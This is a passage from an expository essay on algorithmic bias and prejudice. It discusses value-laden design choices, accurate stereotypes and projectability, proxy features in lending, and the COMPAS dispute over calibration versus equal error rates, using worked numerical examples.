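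Bridewell and colleagues repair the argument by making both premises more exact. In the revised version, people are general learning algorithms, and such algorithms have no social bias before they learn from any data, so neither do people. This conclusion is no longer absurd, but it may be false, because evolution might have given people an inborn tendency to sort one another into groups. Bridewell and colleagues leave that possibility open.

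They also propose using "bias" for both people and programs, but "prejudice" only for people. They argue that a system can be biased in the way a person is only if it can represent alternatives, reason about which of them fit its norms, choose on that basis and act on the choice intentionally. They think today's systems do not meet these conditions. On this usage, we would call the exam model's category biased rather than prejudiced, but its fault would be the same.

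### Are the designer's choices value-laden?

A more careful version of the slogan holds that data and uses may involve moral and social values, but the learning in between need not. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson (2023) argues against this view. Sterkenburg sets out the reasoning in *Values in Machine Learning*: because data underdetermine conclusions, every learning algorithm needs further principles, such as a preference for simple explanations, and justifying those principles eventually depends on social or political values.

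Johnson's example is a sleeping drug whose trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, so women took doses that were too high. Treating one kind of body as typical looks like a preference for simplicity, but choosing the male body reflects men's privileged position.

Sterkenburg thinks that parts of this argument are too hasty. Knowledge of the subject can also fill the gap between data and conclusion. Sterkenburg's examples include a program for reading handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. They designed the network on the assumption that if a detector for some feature, such as a short stroke, is useful in one part of an image, it will be useful in every part. They did so because shapes work this way and because the assumption would make the program more accurate.

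But Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that algorithms are free of values. LeCun and colleagues measured error with a formula that was easy to work with but wasn't necessary for recognizing digits. They also had to judge that envelopes from the Buffalo post office were representative enough. Choices like these involve practical reasons as well as reasons about accuracy, and in other projects they involve social reasons too.

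Johnson also uses the argument from *inductive risk*, which Sterkenburg mostly leaves aside but says philosophers generally consider the strongest. Any program that acts on uncertain evidence needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a program estimates the probability that a shape is a person. If it acts whenever the expected harm of not acting is greater, the threshold is

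harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

For an office light, missing a person and a false alarm may be about equally harmful, which gives a threshold of 50%. For a car that must decide whether to brake, missing a person might be 999 times worse than braking for nothing, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. The designer cannot learn this ratio from any collection of images. A defender of value-free learning can answer that the program should report only the probability and let its users set the threshold. The users would then have to make this value judgement, which would no longer be part of the algorithm.

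If Johnson's argument works, designers cannot escape moral questions about their choices by calling them technical. But this doesn't show that algorithms are prejudiced, because a designer who picks a convenient formula makes a value-laden choice without relying on any idea of what a social group is like.

### What "prejudiced" is true of

Most of these positions are compatible because they answer different questions. LeCun was explaining what caused a particular result, while Stinson asks which parts of a system can contain a fault. The same result can depend on both the photographs and the search method, and an engineer may be able to change it by changing either. The real disagreement is about how often better data would be enough. It might have fixed much of the problem with PULSE but would not have helped in the case of the clinics.

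The working notion of prejudice applies to learned categories, so the prejudice is in the trained model. Unlabelled photographs may be unrepresentative, but they do not put anyone in a category. Labels do, so a file of a biased manager's decisions already contains his categories. A training procedure contains no representation of any group until it receives data, though it may be prone to producing poor ones.

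The model's use matters too, because a picture is representative only of a particular population. If a company moved the attention software from a school where every listening pupil looks at the teacher to one where half the listening pupils look down, its category "attentive" would become prejudiced even though the program had not changed.

### Who should repair it

The person best placed to fix a system may not be the one who caused the fault. The Toronto school boards could have delayed every class until all of them had teachers, without changing the software. The designers of the exam model could have let strong evidence about a pupil outweigh the school's record. A city that relied on Street Bump could have sent its own vehicles through the neighbourhoods with few phones. When the data accurately reflect a racist university, Fazelpour and Danks recommend trying to change the university.

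It is harder to say where the prejudice belongs when many people build on one another's work. Menon and colleagues at Duke University had used a generator built by researchers at Nvidia, who had trained it on photographs from Flickr. The Duke team responded by publishing an account of the bias and its likely sources, which warns later users but does not correct the generated faces. LeCun pointed out that anyone who builds on another group's trained model takes on its biases.

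LeCun also wrote that avoiding bias was more a task for engineers than for researchers, because a biased product does more harm than a biased paper. Deborah Raji, who studies the auditing of AI systems, objected that research sets the norms engineers follow. The PULSE case supports her objection, because the research team released the model's code and other people turned it into a public demonstration before the team had examined the bias.

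If Resnik is right, a hospital or employer that buys a language model cannot remove the model's prejudices, and neither can the people who rate its answers. Only the few companies that train such models could change the design. The buyer can still decide what to use the model for. Bridewell and colleagues suggest adding a second program that checks each proposed decision against explicit standards of fairness, and monitoring the results after deployment. An employer could do both without knowing whether the fault began in the data or in the training, but would first have to decide what counts as fair.

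## Is a category prejudiced if its stereotype is statistically accurate?

A program can treat a group badly even if its data is accurate. Johnson describes three sources of skewed data. Two of them, bad sampling and biased labelling, are mistakes that better data would correct. The third is a society in which, for instance, older people struggle more with computers. A program trained on an accurate record of that society will predict well.

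Johnson points out that the pattern may result from discrimination rather than from anything in older people's nature. Accurate records like these arguably cause many real cases of algorithmic bias, and Johnson asks whether a society shaped by past injustice can have any unproblematic data about people.

The working notion of a prejudiced category does not settle whether a program's category is prejudiced when its stereotype is accurate. The notion covers categories that rest on a stereotype, and a stereotype can be true. But it also requires a fault whose correction would change how the group fares, and an accurate statistic seems to have no fault to correct.

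### Believing a true statistic

Vinten reports the philosopher Thomas Kelly's argument that a well-supported generalisation is not a prejudice. Suppose three people consider the claim that men are more violent than women. One believes it after studying solid evidence. Another has never looked at the evidence and believes it because she dislikes men. The third has seen the evidence but rejects the claim because he doesn't want it to be true. In the ordinary sense, the first person is not prejudiced and the third is. Begby's definition, which requires only a negative stereotype about a group, would count the first as prejudiced but not the third.

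M. Giulia Napolitano uses the example of the statement that women earn less than men. It describes a disadvantage, but people who want to close the gap have to believe it, so it would be odd to call the belief a prejudice.

A program trained on a fair sample of salaries would learn that women earn less than men on average. A company that used it to set salary offers would keep women's pay lower, while a regulator that used it to find firms that underpay women could help close the gap. On Kelly's and Napolitano's view, the company acts wrongly, but its program is no more prejudiced than the regulator's.

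### Why Dalmatians are infertile

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, argues that a belief in an accurate statistic can still be epistemically flawed. The belief includes an implicit assumption about the circumstances in which the statistic would still hold. If that assumption is wrong, the belief will lead to errors even though the statistic is accurate. Munton calls a statistic *projectable* when people can reliably extend it to new cases.

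Hear This Idea illustrates this with dogs. A friend asks whether she should have her Dalmatian spayed. You look up the figures, find that almost all Dalmatians are infertile, and tell her not to bother. But they are infertile because vets spay them, so the figure is not evidence of whether an unspayed Dalmatian is fertile.

A classifier can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a firm has given computer training only to its younger staff, and 16 of its 20 younger employees are good with computers, compared with 6 of its 20 older ones. The firm trains a program on these records, which are all correct, and uses it to choose who should go on the next course. The program favors younger people. But the records cover only how older people do without training, and the firm needs to know how they would do with it. The category is prejudiced under the working notion because its picture of older people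 does not fit the conditions in which the firm applies it. If the firm had instead used the program to predict who will need help with new software tomorrow, the statistic would have held, because the conditions would have been the same as in the records.

Munton's account helps explain why accurate statistics about race can cause unease. Hear This Idea mentions Khalil Gibran Muhammad's book *The Condemnation of Blackness*, which describes how people used racial disparities in crime figures to "write crime into race". They treated a pattern that depended on circumstances as if it would always hold.

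Refusing to extend a statistic to new cases can also be a mistake. Social expectations may partly explain why old people sprint more slowly than young people, but old people would still be slower without them. To know how far a statistic extends, we need to know what causes it. A manager who learns why her older staff struggle can change her expectations. The age program can't make that adjustment because its data contain only ages and labels, so whoever decides how to use it has to supply the reasons.

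Munton's argument does not cover every accurate stereotype. If a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan this year, and conditions have not changed since last year, last year's statistics may be projectable.

### Judging a person by other people

Another view is that it is wrong to judge someone by their group, however reliable the statistic. Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* (2022) discusses the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a party in 1995 at the Cosmos Club in Washington, a historically white club where he was one of the first Black members. A guest who took him for a waiter because most Black people in the building worked there might have been reasoning from an accurate statistic, but she would still have wronged him.

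American courts recognise something like this complaint. Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* describes the case of Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. The amount affected his sentence, but officials had weighed the heroin from only one trip, so the court multiplied that by eight. After Shonubi appealed successfully, prosecutors estimated the total from the average amount found on other smugglers at the same airport. The appeal judge rejected this too, because the figures "relate to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically".

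This kind of reasoning, which Jorgensen calls *actuarial*, uses how often people with certain features did something to estimate how likely this person is to do it. Adding features makes the estimate more personal and can change it a great deal. According to figures that Hear This Idea cites, the average immigrant already in the United States contributes about $58,000 net to public finances over the long run, while the average new immigrant contributes about $260,000. But however narrow the group, the estimate comes from other people's behaviour. The legal philosopher Antony Duff holds that respect for people's autonomy forbids us to call anyone dangerous until their own criminal conduct has shown it.

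Jorgensen thinks the right to be treated as an individual protects people's claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law, and does not forbid the use of statistics. On this account, the authorities may use a feature to predict crime only if people can know about it in advance and choose to avoid it. They may not impose extra burdens on people because of unchosen traits or unjust disadvantages. This would rule out most current uses of prediction in bail decisions and the policing of street crime, though it might permit some uses against white-collar crime.

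These arguments are good reasons to limit what courts do with predictions. They are weaker reasons to call a category prejudiced, because they apply equally to predictions based on accurate and inaccurate descriptions of a group. If judging one person by others were enough to make a program prejudiced, a program that recommends a dose of medicine because it suited patients of similar weight would be prejudiced too.

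### Removing race and keeping the postcode

Engineers often try to prevent unfair treatment by withholding the sensitive attribute. Johnson's *proxy problem* is that other features can take its place. For instance, if the programmer replaced age with trust in Fox News in the age program, it would still tend to classify older people as bad with computers, because the channel's viewers had a median age of 65. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favors features that predict the label, and when age is unavailable, the most predictive feature left may be one that correlates with age.

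Suppose a lender has records on 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and that everyone with a secure job repays and nobody else does. Employers discriminate against group B, so 80 people in group A have secure jobs but only 40 in group B do. Ninety people in group A and 10 in group B live in the north of the city, and the rest live in the south. Within each group, secure jobs are equally common in both districts.

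If the program's only input is race, its most accurate policy is to lend to everyone in group A and nobody in group B. If its only input is postcode, its most accurate policy is to lend to people in the north, where 76 of 100 repay, and not to people in the south, where 44 of 100 do.

| What the program knows | Correct decisions out of 200 | Loans to group A | Loans to group B |
|---|---|---|---|
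| Race | 140 | 100 | 0 |
| Postcode | 132 | 90 | 10 |
| Job security | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| None of these | 120 | 100 | 100 |

Removing race but leaving the postcode changes little. The lender could remove the postcode too, but job security also correlates with race. If the lender removes every feature that correlates with race, the program can only lend to everyone, and 80 of the 200 loans fail.

Johnson sees a dilemma that affects people as much as programs. A philosophy department that wants to avoid bias against women might remove names from job applications and judge candidates by their publications. But this will still disadvantage women, who make up about 25% of philosophy teachers but write only 14% to 16% of the field's published papers. If the department ignores publications, it loses what looks like a reasonable measure of a good candidate. Johnson adds that this measure is not neutral,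 because unjust conditions have shaped what counts as academic success. Some of the accuracy the department would lose is therefore only agreement with a questionable standard.

The dilemma is less severe for some proxies than for others. If the lender knows who has a secure job, it can drop both race and postcode without losing any accuracy. The race-based program was right about the averages, but it refused 40 people in group B who would have repaid. Its category of reliable borrowers was too coarse to include them, which makes it prejudiced under the working notion. The program that uses job security avoids this mistake. Group B still gets half as many loans because employers discriminate against its members, and changing the lender's program would not end that discrimination.

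One way to stop a program from relying on a proxy is to remove the proxy's correlation with the outcome from the training examples. Johnson imagines a program that learns what a president looks like from everyone who has run for the office, using skin tone and how feminine a person's clothes are. More examples of women who won would make clothing useless as a guide. But such examples are scarce because of past discrimination, and a programmer cannot create more. Another approach is to let the program use race openly to counteract the proxies. Johnson is sympathetic to this but leaves the details for later work. For these reasons, Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

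### COMPAS

Criminal courts face the same problem when they predict whether defendants will reoffend. According to Jorgensen, the first statistical tools for this helped parole boards in Chicago in 1933. The tools sorted prisoners into nine groups by facts such as marital status, work history and earlier arrests, and reported how often police had rearrested past members of each group. In 2002, a company then called Northpointe developed COMPAS, which gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10 that courts in several American states use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. COMPAS does not receive defendants' race, but Johnson notes that it receives other features that together correlate with race.

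In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Johnson reports that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. It more often labelled white defendants low-risk when they went on to reoffend. Jorgensen adds that the overall rate of mistakes was the same for both races, so the difference was in the kind of mistake.

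Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing for everyone. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Algorithms in the justice system* (2018), the company showed that at each of the ten scores, Black and white defendants reoffended at very similar rates. Scores with this property are called *calibrated*.

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers. Suppose a program scores people in two groups, A and B, as either "high" or "low". In both groups, 70% of the people with a high score reoffend and 30% of those with a low score do. The only difference is that high scores are more common in group A.

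| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50, of whom 35 reoffend | 20, of whom 14 reoffend |
| Low score | 50, of whom 15 reoffend | 80, of whom 24 reoffend |
| Did not reoffend but had a high score | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Reoffended but had a low score | 15 of 50 (30%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

The program is wrong about 30 people in each group, and its scores are calibrated. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to have a high score as those in the other group.

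### Why calibration and equal errors conflict

A better program could not avoid this conflict unless it were perfect. Johnson cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), which uses average scores. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, known as its base rate. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, they add up to the number of people who reoffend, so the group's average score is p. Let x be the average score of those who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't. Then

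p = p·x + (1 − p)·y

and therefore

p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

To treat the two groups alike in this sense, the program must have the same x and the same y for both. In group A, p is 0.5, so y must equal 1 − x. In group B, p is 0.38, so y must equal about 0.61 × (1 − x). Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, so the program must be certain and correct about everyone. If the program gives only two scores, equal error rates would make x and y equal across the groups, so equal error rates are also impossible unless the program is perfect.

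The proof applies to any two groups with different base rates, and to human judges as well as programs. ProPublica's finding is therefore not enough to show that COMPAS is prejudiced, since an imperfect tool with calibrated scores would produce some such gap whenever the recorded base rates differed.

A calibrated score can still be prejudiced. The lender's program that uses only race could give everyone in group A an 80% chance of repaying and everyone in group B a 40% chance. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but they ignore all the differences among members of group B. To find out whether a risk score is prejudiced in this way, researchers would have to check whether better information about defendants would reveal different risks among people with the same score.

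### Accurate about arrests or about crime?

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on official records of who reoffended. *AI in the dock* points out that such records are a good standard only to the extent that past policing and court processes were fair. The convictions used in the study of criminals' faces had the same problem.

Suppose police rearrest 30 of every 100 people with a certain score in each of two groups, so the score is calibrated for rearrest. If police patrol one group's neighbourhoods heavily and catch three quarters of those who reoffend, 40 of the 100 actually reoffended. If they catch only half in the other group, 60 did. The two groups get the same score even though the second group's real risk is 50% higher. The program is accurate about arrests but prejudiced as a measure of dangerousness, because its labels are unrepresentative of who commits crimes. ProPublica's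 comparison of error rates could not reveal this problem either, because it used the same arrest records to determine who reoffended.

This matters more for some crimes than others. New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* says that some tools predict only violent crime, which appears less susceptible to this kind of racial bias than drug crime. But many places still use tools that predict arrest for any offence, including petty street crime. The distortion is hard to measure because the crimes that would reveal it were never recorded.

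A court also has to decide what it needs to predict. If a judge wants to know how likely a defendant is to hurt someone, an estimate of how likely the police are to arrest him for any offense is the wrong measure, even if it is correct.

### Is it algorithmic bias at all?

Begby devotes a chapter of *Prejudice* to whether automated risk assessment is a case of algorithmic bias. According to McKenna, Begby finds it hard to see what is epistemically wrong with relying on risk scores, especially since the alternative, human judgement, is far less reliable. Yet the results are plainly unjust, because white offenders are more likely than Black offenders to receive lenient sentences. Begby concludes that people can follow the evidence and still wrong others, so our epistemic and moral obligations can diverge.

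Some philosophers try to close this gap by arguing that a belief needs more evidence when it could wrong someone. On this view, a score that justifies sending a defendant a reminder about his court date might not justify believing that he is dangerous. *Sexist Beliefs in a Sexist World* calls such views revisionist and contrasts them with purism, on which only the evidence counts. Begby replies that a higher standard does not remove the conflict, because the evidence may be strong enough to meet it.

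McKenna's objection to Begby concerns false beliefs, so it has little force if the statistics are true. Madva (2022), in *Shadowboxing with Social Justice Warriors*, makes two objections that apply more directly to accurate stereotypes. The first is that people ordinarily use "prejudice" for an objectionable attitude that involves feeling, while Begby uses it for any unfavourable stereotype, so the conclusion that prejudice can be rational is less surprising than it sounds. The second is that Begby dismisses decades of research by Lee Jussim and colleagues on how accurate stereotypes are, arguing that all stereotypes are generics. Madva replies that some stereotypes take other forms. Risk scores support Madva here, since a score of 70% is not a loose generalisation and researchers can check it against outcomes.

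If human judges are worse than a risk score, that is a good reason to prefer the score, but it shows only that the score may be less prejudiced than they are. The problem with arrest records is epistemic, so anyone who defends a score as accurate has to answer it before turning to morality.

Suppose a county finds a reliable way to record who actually reoffends, checks that no better information would separate people with the same score, and updates its risk-scoring program whenever conditions change. One racial group still reoffends more often, because more of its members leave prison without work or a home. The program's scores accurately describe that group under present conditions, so the category "high risk" is not prejudiced under the working notion of prejudice.

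The county's courts could still treat the group unjustly. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness, told the science website Massive that even perfect prediction would not solve the problem, because society's ideas of what crime is and who is likely to commit it are already racialised, and the courts punish people judged high-risk by taking away their liberty. Mayson likewise argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that excluding inputs that correlate with race, adjusting the algorithm to equalise its predictions, and abandoning algorithms altogether are all at best superficial and at worst counterproductive, because the source of the inequality lies elsewhere.

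The county could instead use the scores to decide who gets a job or a flat first. If this worked, fewer people with high scores would reoffend, and the old statistics would no longer be true of them. Unless the county then retrained the program, its category would become prejudiced against the people the county had helped.
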